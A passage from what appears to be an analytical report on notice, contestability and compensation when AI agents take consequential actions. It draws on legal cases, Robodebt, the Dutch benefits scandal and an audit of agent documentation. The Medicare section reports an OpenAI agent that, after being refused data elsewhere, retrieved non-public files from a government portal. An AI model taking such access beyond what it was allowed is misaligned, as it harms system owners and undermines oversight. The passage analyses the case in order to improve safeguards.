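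*Seven County* suggests another gap in public review. In some places, closing a family's welfare case may lead another office's agent to stop their food aid or health insurance. If each agency studies only its own agent, the combined loss may go unstudied, even though it could be what causes the family to lose their home.

### Do affected people have a say in AI impact assessments?

Canada and the European Union require assessments before some AI systems go into use. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before putting a system into use, the department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The questionnaire places the system on one of four levels, defined partly by how reversible its effects are, from brief and reversible at Level I to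 irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

In one respect this protects people better than NEPA does, because a high score limits what the department may do. A welfare agent at Level III couldn't close cases by itself. But the department calculates the score, and its officials may reason that back payments fully reverse a mistaken closure, choose a lower level and let the agent decide alone. A recipient who was evicted while waiting for her money could explain why that is wrong. The questionnaire asks about consultation with people outside the department, but the recipient has no general right to see a draft, comment on it and get an answer.

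Article 27 of the EU AI Act, once it applies, will require certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. It then reports the results to a supervisory authority. A European welfare agency would therefore have to consider wrongful closures in advance.

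The agency wouldn't have to consult anyone who receives benefits. The Act's explanatory recitals suggest involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require this. The agency describes people on benefits as a category in its assessment, and they can take part only if the agency invites them. Article 27 also doesn't require the agency to wait for the authority's approval.

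## Who is told before an agent acts, and can they object?

A person can object to a particular action only if she hears about it in time. The notice must reach her, state what will happen and why, leave her time to respond, and name someone who can stop the action. A notice that fails on one of these points can be nearly worthless. The Memphis utility's "final notice" reached customers well before the cut-off but didn't include instructions for disputing the bill. The detainees in Texas knew what was about to happen but had only about a day's notice and no instructions for contesting it.

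### The letters that came back

American courts worked out the general standard for notice in disputes about trusts and houses. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a New York bank had pooled the money of 113 trusts in one fund. It asked a court to approve its accounts for a certain period, which would end the beneficiaries' right to complain about how it had managed the money during that time. State law required only a newspaper notice, published for four weeks, that named the trusts but not their beneficiaries.

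The Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" and let them object. The sender has to choose a method that someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might use. The bank in that case had many beneficiaries' addresses because it regularly sent them their income, so it could write to them and couldn't rely on their happening to see small print at the back of a newspaper.

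*Jones v. Flowers* (2006) concerned a failed notice. Gary Jones had moved out of his house in Little Rock, Arkansas, when he and his wife separated. His mortgage company had always paid the property tax, but after he paid off the mortgage, nobody did. A state official sent him a certified letter warning that the state would sell the house, but no one signed for it and the post office returned it. The official later published a notice in a newspaper, found a buyer and sent a second letter, which also came back. The state then sold the house, worth about $80,000, for about $21,000.

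The Supreme Court ruled five to three that once the state knew the letter had failed, it should have tried another way to notify Jones, if one was practicable. It could have sent an ordinary letter, which needs no signature, or put a notice on the front door. It didn't have to search for his new address.

These rulings don't bind private companies, but they are a useful model for agents. A company can often learn within minutes that an email has bounced, much sooner than the Arkansas official learned that the notice had failed. Its software should then hold the action and try another channel. Silence after a successful delivery is harder to interpret, because the person may agree, may not care or may not have looked. American law requires a reasonable attempt to inform the person, not proof that they read the notice. But if the action can't be undone, a company could reasonably wait for an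 answer.

### Who gets the prompt?

Agents today mostly give notice through a confirmation prompt to the user. This can work well for the user, because the agent waits as long as she needs and she can stop the action herself. But the prompt also has to show her what is wrong. The user whose agent mistyped her daughter's phone number might well approve "Send $1,000 to this number?", since few people would spot one wrong digit. If the prompt instead included the name on the recipient's account and a notice that she had never paid him before, she would have a reason to object before the payment became final.

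Frequent prompts may also train people to click without reading. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The company cited this figure when introducing a feature that replaces many prompts with an automated check. In its earlier study of agents' autonomy, new users approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%.

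A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Suppose a user approves 930 of an agent's 1,000 requests. If 20 of the proposed actions were harmful, the user may have refused all 20 along with 50 harmless ones, or may have approved all 20. To tell whether users are paying attention, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful, for instance by planting some, and check whether people miss more of them as the day goes on. The rise in automatic approval is just as ambiguous, because experienced users may be tired of prompts or may have learned which tasks are safe to leave to the agent.

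People can also approve a bad action after reading about it carefully. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, and found that users easily put unwarranted trust in plans that looked plausible. Fewer prompts would not solve that problem, but prompts that showed independent information, such as the name on the account, might.

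Shi and DiFranzo warn that constantly asking users for approval can lead to "habituation, fatigue, and superficial consent", but they studied documents and have no data on users. They advise saving prompts for when an action is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the user. In that last case, the system also has to find out whether the user has authority over everyone affected. For example, before cancelling a flight for two, the airline's software has to check whether the user may cancel a companion's seat, and perhaps ask the companion.

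Research on agents' permissions also focuses on the person who delegates the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented deployments reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and contestable afterwards. Its framework puts human users at the top of a chain of authority, together with people whose data or consent the task involves, who could include the companion. But it lets him contest the cancellation only "after the fact", when the airline may already have sold his seat.

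### What 63 documents disclose

Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents, including research papers, technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They found few clear checkpoints or routes for challenging an action. They also recorded how often a document mentioned a control without fully explaining it.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
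|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The checkpoint and recovery rows each omit one document because the researchers judged that the function didn't apply to it. A function counted as clearly visible only if the document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail for a reader to recognise its role. A general statement that a human is "in the loop" made a checkpoint only partly visible, unless the document also said when the human stepped in and for which actions. A feedback form didn't count as a clear route for contestation unless the document described a review. Many documents mention oversight without explaining how anyone could use it to stop an action.

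Shi and DiFranzo hand-picked only documents that described a system that does more than answer a single question and gave enough detail to assess at least two functions. They later searched a scholarly database, which returned 917 records after they removed duplicates, and read 15 promising candidates but added none. Because they selected informative documents, the low counts don't come from picking unusually brief ones, but the sample also doesn't represent agents in general. One person coded the documents, and no independent second coder checked how consistently that person applied the categories.

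The audit can't detect controls that the documents leave out. Suppose an airline holds every cancellation for a day and phones the passengers, but its engineers publish only a paper about the agent's accuracy. The audit would probably classify contestability as unclear, even though any passenger could object. The audit therefore doesn't show that only one agent in 63 lets people contest its actions. It also classified contestability as explicitly absent in only three documents.

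Non-disclosure still matters more for contestation than for recovery. A backup can save a customer's data even if she has never heard of it, as happened at Railway, but people can't use a complaints route they don't know exists. The airline could solve this by telling passengers about the route directly, without publishing anything for researchers, but it would have to tell the companion as well as the user who made the booking.

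According to Shi and DiFranzo, an affected outsider may need to know only which action involves her, whose authority the agent claims, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction, rather than the agent's full record. The companion could receive a message like this: "At 6 p.m. tomorrow we will cancel your seat to Lisbon at the request of the person who booked it. To keep it, reply to this message or call us and give reference 4172." The reference number lets an employee who takes the call find and pause the right cancellation.

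### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian eastern time.

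| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
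| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day earlier. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing the past activity of models in training, so it could not have warned anyone in June.

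The notice came far too late to prevent the disclosure. The point of commitment passed when the agent retrieved the files, so t<sub>c</sub> was at most about an hour, while t<sub>d</sub> was 84 days. OpenAI could have sent the notice about 29 days earlier, as soon as it had recorded the incident, but neither that nor a phone call on the morning of 19 June would have kept the files private.

An earlier message would still have let the agency repair the weakness sooner and look for other intruders. The weakness was there when the agency checked in September, so the portal had stayed exposed for a month after OpenAI knew about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

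The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Infobae reports that the data were aggregated statistics without personal information. If the agent had opened patient records, the same delay would have left patients unaware for three months that an outsider had their data.

OpenAI emailed an address that the agency had set up for the public to report security problems, and offered to brief the agency's security staff. But staff checked the inbox only once a day, and the email went unseen for almost 36 hours. By the standard in *Mullane*, a company that really wanted to inform a government that its agent had entered a government system would probably also have telephoned someone senior. The agency then added its own delays, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

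At the time, OpenAI could decide whether to tell the government. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also argued, after its agents targeted a wiki, that the industry had no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models. The lack of a standard may explain uncertainty about which incidents to publish, but it is a weak reason to delay telling a system's owner that an agent has entered it, because the owner may need to make repairs.

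The Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Ministers describe mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says a new regulator could penalise companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government. Such penalties would shorten delays like the one between 12 August and 10 September, but companies would still be reporting incidents that had already happened.

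To prevent a disclosure like this one, someone would have to intervene while the agent is still working. The agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Software could have paused the agent after that failure and asked a person at OpenAI whether the agent should look elsewhere. That person might have told it to use only published figures.

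OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he said this had let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but New South Wales still learned of the access after it happened. An alarm protects the files only if the agent stops before opening them and waits for someone to respond.

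### Unknown people, private facts and fraudsters

Even a careful company can't always notify everyone in advance. In *Mullane*, the Court allowed newspaper notice for beneficiaries whom the bank couldn't identify or find with reasonable effort, because no better method was practical. It added that when many people share an interest, notice that reaches most of them tends to protect the rest, since those who receive it can object. The New York court had also appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Mullane, to represent beneficiaries entitled to income from the fund, including unknown ones, and he challenged the notice.

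Suppose a photo-sharing company wants its agent to delete 40,000 accounts that nobody has opened for three years. Emailing all the owners costs little, so their number is a poor excuse for not telling them. Some emails will bounce, and some owners will have died. The company could ask someone outside the project to do what Mullane did and represent the people it can't reach. After looking at a sample of the accounts, that person might object that relatives of dead owners would want to keep the photos. That kind of objection should pause the whole batch, while an owner who just wants to keep her own photos needs to stop only the deletion of her account.

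Shared notice works less well for individual mistakes, so the recipient the welfare agency's agent mistakes for another woman needs her own letter. But if companies sent everyone a notice about every small change, people would soon ignore them, just as users may ignore prompts. Individual notices are best kept for R3 and R4 actions, and for reversible actions that could cause lasting harm before anyone reverses them, such as stopping someone's benefits.

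**A notice can disclose the facts it is meant to protect.** Suppose a clinic's agent is about to email a patient's test results to the wrong address. If the clinic first sends that address a warning that names the test, the warning discloses much of what the results would have. It would be safer to text a phone number the patient has already confirmed and say only that a document is waiting for her approval. She could then log in to see the details. Sending a notice is also irreversible, so the clinic's software should check its recipient and contents as carefully as those of any other message.

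The reason for an action can be private too. If an employee's agent cancels a meeting because she has a hospital appointment, her colleagues need to know that the meeting is off and whom to ask about a new date, but not why. Keeping the reason private is harder when someone needs it to object. Suppose a company's agent is about to suspend a worker's access to a building because a colleague has accused him of harassment. A full explanation could expose the colleague, but without one the worker can't answer the accusation. The company could tell him the date and the alleged conduct, withhold the name, and let someone independent read the complaint. He may still guess who made it, or need the name to answer properly, so no wording fully protects both of them.

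**A warning can also defeat a lawful purpose.** If a bank's agent suspects an account holds stolen money and tells the owner it will freeze the account tomorrow, an owner who is a fraudster could empty it tonight. In American law, whether the government must give notice before seizing property depends partly on whether someone could remove the property after a warning. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht used to carry drugs without prior notice, because someone could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it generally required notice and a hearing before the government seized a house, which can't be moved. A court order against selling the house would have protected the government's claim until the hearing.

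By the same reasoning, the bank may freeze the money before telling the owner, but should tell her immediately afterwards, if the law allows, and name someone who can lift the freeze. A mistaken freeze can cause a rent payment to fail, so she needs a quick answer. Once the money is secured, the bank has less reason for secrecy and can usually warn her before closing the account, because she can no longer use the warning to move the money. A person at the bank should decide whether secrecy is necessary, since an agent that wrongly flags fraud would also wrongly withhold the warning.

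The Medicare case had a similar reason for secrecy, because a public announcement before Services Australia had repaired the portal could have attracted other intruders. That could justify waiting until late September to tell the public, but not the delay in telling Services Australia, which had to make the repair.

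## Can money stand in for reversal?

When nobody could object in time, the person harmed can usually still ask for compensation, which is something else, usually money, given in place of what was lost. Compensation works as well as restoration for the misdirected $1,000, because any other $1,000 is worth the same to the user, but not for irreparable harm such as the disclosure of a patient's test results.

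### Ask first, or pay afterwards

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers a vocabulary for this choice. An entitlement is anything the law protects for someone, such as her house or her bodily integrity. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price she accepts, so she can refuse every offer. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without her consent if he pays a value that a court or official sets. An inalienable entitlement is one she can't sell even if she wants to. All three rules can apply to the same house. A neighbour needs the owner's agreement to buy it, the government can take it for a road if it pays her, and she can't validly sell it while drunk.

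Liability rules are useful because getting consent first can be more trouble than it is worth. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Its 100,000 citizens would pay $100 each, or $10 million, and the owners would accept $8,000 each, or $8 million. Everyone could gain, but the sale will fail if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. Owners can't hold out if the state can take the land at a price it sets. Accidents are similar, since a driver can't negotiate beforehand with everyone he might hit.

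The official price may be wrong. Suppose an owner says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place. Officials can't tell, so they pay the market value and may leave him worse off.

A property rule lets a person veto an agent's action, while a liability rule only lets her claim money afterwards. The argument that getting consent beforehand costs too much seems weaker for many agents than for drivers, who can't know in advance whom they will hit. An airline's agent that is about to cancel a travelling companion's seat has his name and probably his phone number, so asking him first would cost no more than a text message. If the airline may cancel first and pay later, and he misses a funeral as a result, someone else decides how much that loss was worth to him.

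### The same ends or different ones

In *Theories of compensation* (2010), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that paying people afterwards doesn't entitle society to do whatever it likes to them. Some acts are permissible without compensation, some only with it, and some not even then. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of compensation, which Page and Heyward apply to the victims of climate change in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (2016). Means-replacing compensation gives a person other means to the same ends, for example by letting a farmer who loses his equipment in a storm buy more and go on farming. Ends-displacing compensation helps him pursue different ends that leave him equally well off overall, for example by retraining him if drought forces him to give up farming. Page and Heyward consider the second kind inferior because the farmer can't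 continue the life he had.

After a farmer's loss, other people have to guess what would satisfy him. An economist might argue that he has no complaint if he is just as satisfied in his new job. That would be convincing if he had agreed to the exchange beforehand, but then a property rule would have protected him.

If a supplier's agent deletes a car rental firm's bookings, a property rule would have required the supplier to get the firm's agreement first. A liability rule instead makes the supplier pay for the staff time spent rebuilding the bookings from emails and for the profit lost on idle cars. Most of this compensation is means-replacing, because the firm needed the bookings to rent out cars and can still do that. But the same command could delete a historian's recordings of villagers who have since died. Money can't buy her new interviews with them, and writing a book from the recordings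 may have been her aim for ten years.

Page and Heyward suggest listening to how people describe what they have lost. For some Inuit, caribou provide food, which a shop could replace, but hunting them is also part of a way of life. A company that pays a flat rate per lost gigabyte won't find out which kind of loss it has caused.

A clinic's agent breaks a property rule if it emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer without the consent the rule requires. If the employer then dismisses her, money can replace her wages until she finds another job, but it can't give her back control over who knows her diagnosis. Any payment for that loss is ends-displacing. It might, for example, help her move to a town where nobody has heard.

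Money can do even less after a death. Suppose a hospital's agent deletes an allergy warning, and a patient dies after a nurse gives him penicillin. Money can replace his income, so his children can stay in their home, but it can't compensate him, and a payment for his family's grief can only buy them other things. A property rule doesn't fit either, because the law wouldn't let him sell the hospital a right to kill him. The sensible rule is to stop the agent from deleting such warnings on its own, however much the hospital could pay.

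When money is not enough, Page and Heyward recommend public apologies, memorials and a commitment to prevent the harm from happening again. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, similarly distinguishes compensation that expresses regret from compensation that only makes up for a loss. An agent could send the money and draft the apology, but the family would probably want it to come from someone who could have prevented the death.

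### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for social security overpayments. The system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging gave her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have underreported her income. Unless she gave enough evidence to explain the difference, the government treated the supposed overpayment as a debt.

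Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly from their tax refunds and bank accounts. An appeals tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, and the government had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful. So people could win their own appeals while the system kept making the same mistake with others.

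The government returned the money fairly quickly after abandoning the scheme. By June 2021 it had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had collected, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government knew how much it had taken from each person, but nobody had recorded how going without the money had affected them. A first settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge thought the claims for distress were weak and saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

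A public inquiry then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, which added A$475 million in compensation to the first A$112 million. Most of the harm had happened by 2019, but the claims became much more valuable when the victims obtained the government's records. People harmed by an agent may also have weaker claims if the company keeps its logs to itself.

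Claimants whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving further loss. Some others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. They will get about A$3,500 each on average, after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the appeal. An earlier article in The New Daily (2025) noted that class action settlements rarely match the actual damage.

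According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began. Up to a fifth of the second settlement's A$548.5 million total cost goes to lawyers, administrators and the funder. Tax or benefit rules can also reduce the payments. The Australian Government promises new laws to prevent this in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

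Two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices took part in the proceedings. Under the settlement, people close to someone who died can claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. Grief alone isn't enough. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the victims' suffering.

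### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros over a small paperwork mistake. Software helped select whom to check, but the ruinous debts resulted from officials' decisions and a harsh reading of the law. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

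The Dutch government had by then promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. Officials had assessed the applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the parliament. Figures from the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, show that about 60% of recognised victims received exactly €30,000 and the rest received more. The government had paid over €1.7 billion by then.

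| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | About 69,500 applicants, not all of them victims |
| Standard payment | A$1,000 or A$1,750 | €30,000 |
| Average payment | About A$3,500 per registered claimant, if they share the whole sum | About €40,400 per recognised victim |
| What it covers | Harm beyond the refunded debts | Wrongly reclaimed benefits and other harm |
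| Expected end | Mid-2028 or later | Late 2027 |

The flat €30,000 spares many parents from proving their losses. It also means that someone who lost €3,000 gets as much as someone who lost €25,000. When members of parliament asked how often the payment exceeded the actual damage, the government answered with the amounts it had paid. The government probably doesn't know, since a flat payment is meant to avoid measuring the damage.

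The Dutch government also did more to help victims resume their lives. According to Officiële bekendmakingen, it cancelled public debts and paid off arrears on private ones for nearly all parents whose debt problems arose during the scandal. A family that used every scheme received about €117,500 on average, not counting compensation for additional damage. Palmen (2026), the responsible state secretary, describes separate schemes for children, former partners and surviving relatives. Even so, questions from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, give a planned end date almost seven years after the government resigned.

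Paying off a family's debt doesn't give back the years they spent in it. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of parents affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal who had lived in court-ordered care between 2015 and 2021. It later compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely overall, but that average doesn't show what happened in any one family. A mother who lost her home and then her child can't show what would have happened without the debt.

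### Why a valid claim may pay little

A claimant usually has to prove that the wrongful act caused her loss. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing, one on suspicion of smoking marijuana and the other for wearing an earring. The U.S. Supreme Court held that denying them a hearing was wrong even if they deserved the suspensions. But unless the pupils proved that the denial had harmed them, they could recover no more than one dollar. The schools owed nothing for the missed classes if they would have suspended the pupils even after a fair hearing.

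The welfare recipient whom an agent confused with another woman could meet this test, because a hearing would have revealed the mistake. But the agent might also close, without notice, the cases of 1,000 people who really were ineligible. Unless they could prove distress or another injury from being denied a hearing, the agency would owe them $1,000 in all, before legal fees. That is far less than 1,000 hearings would cost, so damages alone give the agency little reason to hold them.

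Proof is harder still when the harm has several possible causes. Suppose an agent leaks the records of 10,000 patients, and 200 of them become victims of identity fraud within a year. In a similar group without the leak, 150 would have been victims anyway. With p<sub>1</sub> as the risk after the leak and p<sub>0</sub> as the risk without it, the chance that the leak caused a particular patient's fraud is roughly

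(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / p<sub>1</sub> = (2% − 1.5%) / 2% = 25%.

None of the 200 patients can show from these figures that the leak more likely than not harmed her, although it probably harmed about 50 of them. Page and Heyward discuss the same difficulty with storms and climate change. One answer is to accept that a polluter "helped to cause" a loss by making it more likely. Another is to pay victims from a common fund without tracing each loss to whoever caused it. A court could also award each patient a quarter of her loss, but courts do this only in a few kinds of case.

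The claimant then has to find someone who is liable and can pay. After PocketOS lost its database, Crane could blame the coding tool, the model, the hosting company and his own misplaced token. The rental firms had a contract only with PocketOS, which might not have survived their claims if the data had stayed lost. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid in a year. A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, which is part of Steven Shavell's case for regulating some risks in advance.

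### Who pays in 2026?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can often claim from an importer or another company inside it.

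These rules would help the family of the patient who died, if the agent was defective. They also cover destroyed data, unless it's used for professional purposes. A family could claim for photos that a defective agent deleted if they couldn't recover them for free, but PocketOS couldn't claim for its database. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself, so the rules wouldn't normally cover the $1,000 payment or the leaked diagnosis. The patient whose diagnosis leaked would have to rely on data protection law. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that claimants under that law must show actual damage, though it needn't be serious.

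The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, including some that the product rules leave out. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's rules of proof.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five business days. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. The victim doesn't have to find the fraudster or prove that either bank made a mistake, but her bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse the claim if she was grossly negligent.

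Like the power to hold suspicious payments, the scheme does not help when an agent enters a wrong digit. It is also unclear whether the scheme applies when a fraudster tricks the agent without ever contacting the user, because the rules describe a consumer who is deceived into paying. Regulators could fix this by treating deception of the agent as deception of the user, who could otherwise lose protection by delegating the payment.

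A company can also be liable for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. His loss was easy to value because it was the difference between two fares. But the decision came about 15 months after his purchase, and many people wouldn't pursue a few hundred dollars for that long.

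Insurance can provide money that a small firm doesn't have, and higher premiums can push careless firms to improve. But an ordinary business policy may not cover an agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Specialist insurers sell separate cover for AI failures, but the people an agent might harm have no easy way to check whether its operator has bought any.

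### Where payment is enough

For rare mistakes that cost only money, paying afterwards can be better than any of the checks before an action. Suppose a shop's agent issues 50,000 refunds a year and gets 10 of them wrong. Each mistake leaves a customer $300 short and costs the shop another $200 to sort out, so repairing all ten costs $5,000. Having an employee check every refund for 50 cents would cost $25,000 and delay 49,990 correct refunds. With p as the chance of a mistake, L as the loss, a as the cost of handling a claim and c as the cost of a check, it is cheaper to pay later if

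p(L + a) < c.

Here the left side is 10 cents. The calculation even assumes that the employee catches every mistake, which favours checking.

Compensation also gives the shop a reason to take care without anyone telling it how. If a $2,000 software repair would halve the mistakes and save the shop $2,500 a year, the shop will probably make the repair. A regulator might not know that the repair exists. This is why Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

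The same formula would be misleading for the welfare recipient's lost apartment, because L would have to include something a payment can't replace. A low error rate reduces the number of people who lose their homes, but it doesn't make the payment worth more to the people who still lose them.

The shop's incentive also depends on customers getting their money. If only three of the ten notice the mistake and complain, the shop pays $1,500 a year, and the $2,000 repair saves it only $750. Low claim rates are likely, since the number of people who registered for the second Robodebt settlement was less than a third of the number who had received unlawful debts. For a wrong refund, though, the shop can compare its refunds with its sales records every month and pay what it owes without waiting for a claim.

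## Does automated-decision law cover agents that act?

A right that a person can use before the harm would be worth more to her than compensation afterward. Many countries have laws on decisions that computers make about people. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

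The GDPR's examples of automated decisions are a computer refusing an online loan application or screening out a job application. AI agents also take actions such as deleting data, making payments and cancelling orders. Whether Article 22 covers these actions depends on what counts as a decision, how much human involvement takes it outside the rule, and how serious its effect must be.

### When does the agent decide?

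Suppose a property company lets an agent manage its flats. On Monday the agent reads the payment records and marks a tenant as three months behind on her rent. On Tuesday it chooses to end her lease. On Wednesday it emails her the termination and switches off her electronic key. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats prediction, decision and execution as separate stages. Article 22 applies to the decision, which most people would place on Tuesday.

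A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may place the decision earlier. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant whom a bank had refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it supplied the score but the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't made the decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

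By the same reasoning, the agent's mark on Monday could already count as the decision if a termination almost always follows. That would help the tenant, because on Monday she still has her flat. But the argument is less certain when one company does both steps, because the gap the Court closed arises when the steps are split between two companies. Article 22 also doesn't require anyone to tell her on Monday that the agent has marked her.

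The word "solely" could let companies avoid the rule by adding a person to the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) warns that this person may follow the computer's advice blindly. The European data protection authorities' guidelines therefore count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and actually considers the case. An employee who approves 200 terminations without reading them doesn't meet that standard.

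Human involvement in an agent's actions often comes at the start. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes choosing a goal, which the user does, from choosing how to reach it, which the user leaves to the agent. If a manager tells an agent to "deal with unpaid rent" and it terminates a tenancy, the manager has set the goal but hasn't considered that tenant, so the termination probably still counts as solely automated.

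The rule can work against the tenant if an employee reviews her case. If he spends ten minutes on the file but doesn't notice that it contains another tenant's payments, the decision is no longer solely automated, and she loses the right to contest it under Article 22, although the mistake and its consequences are the same.

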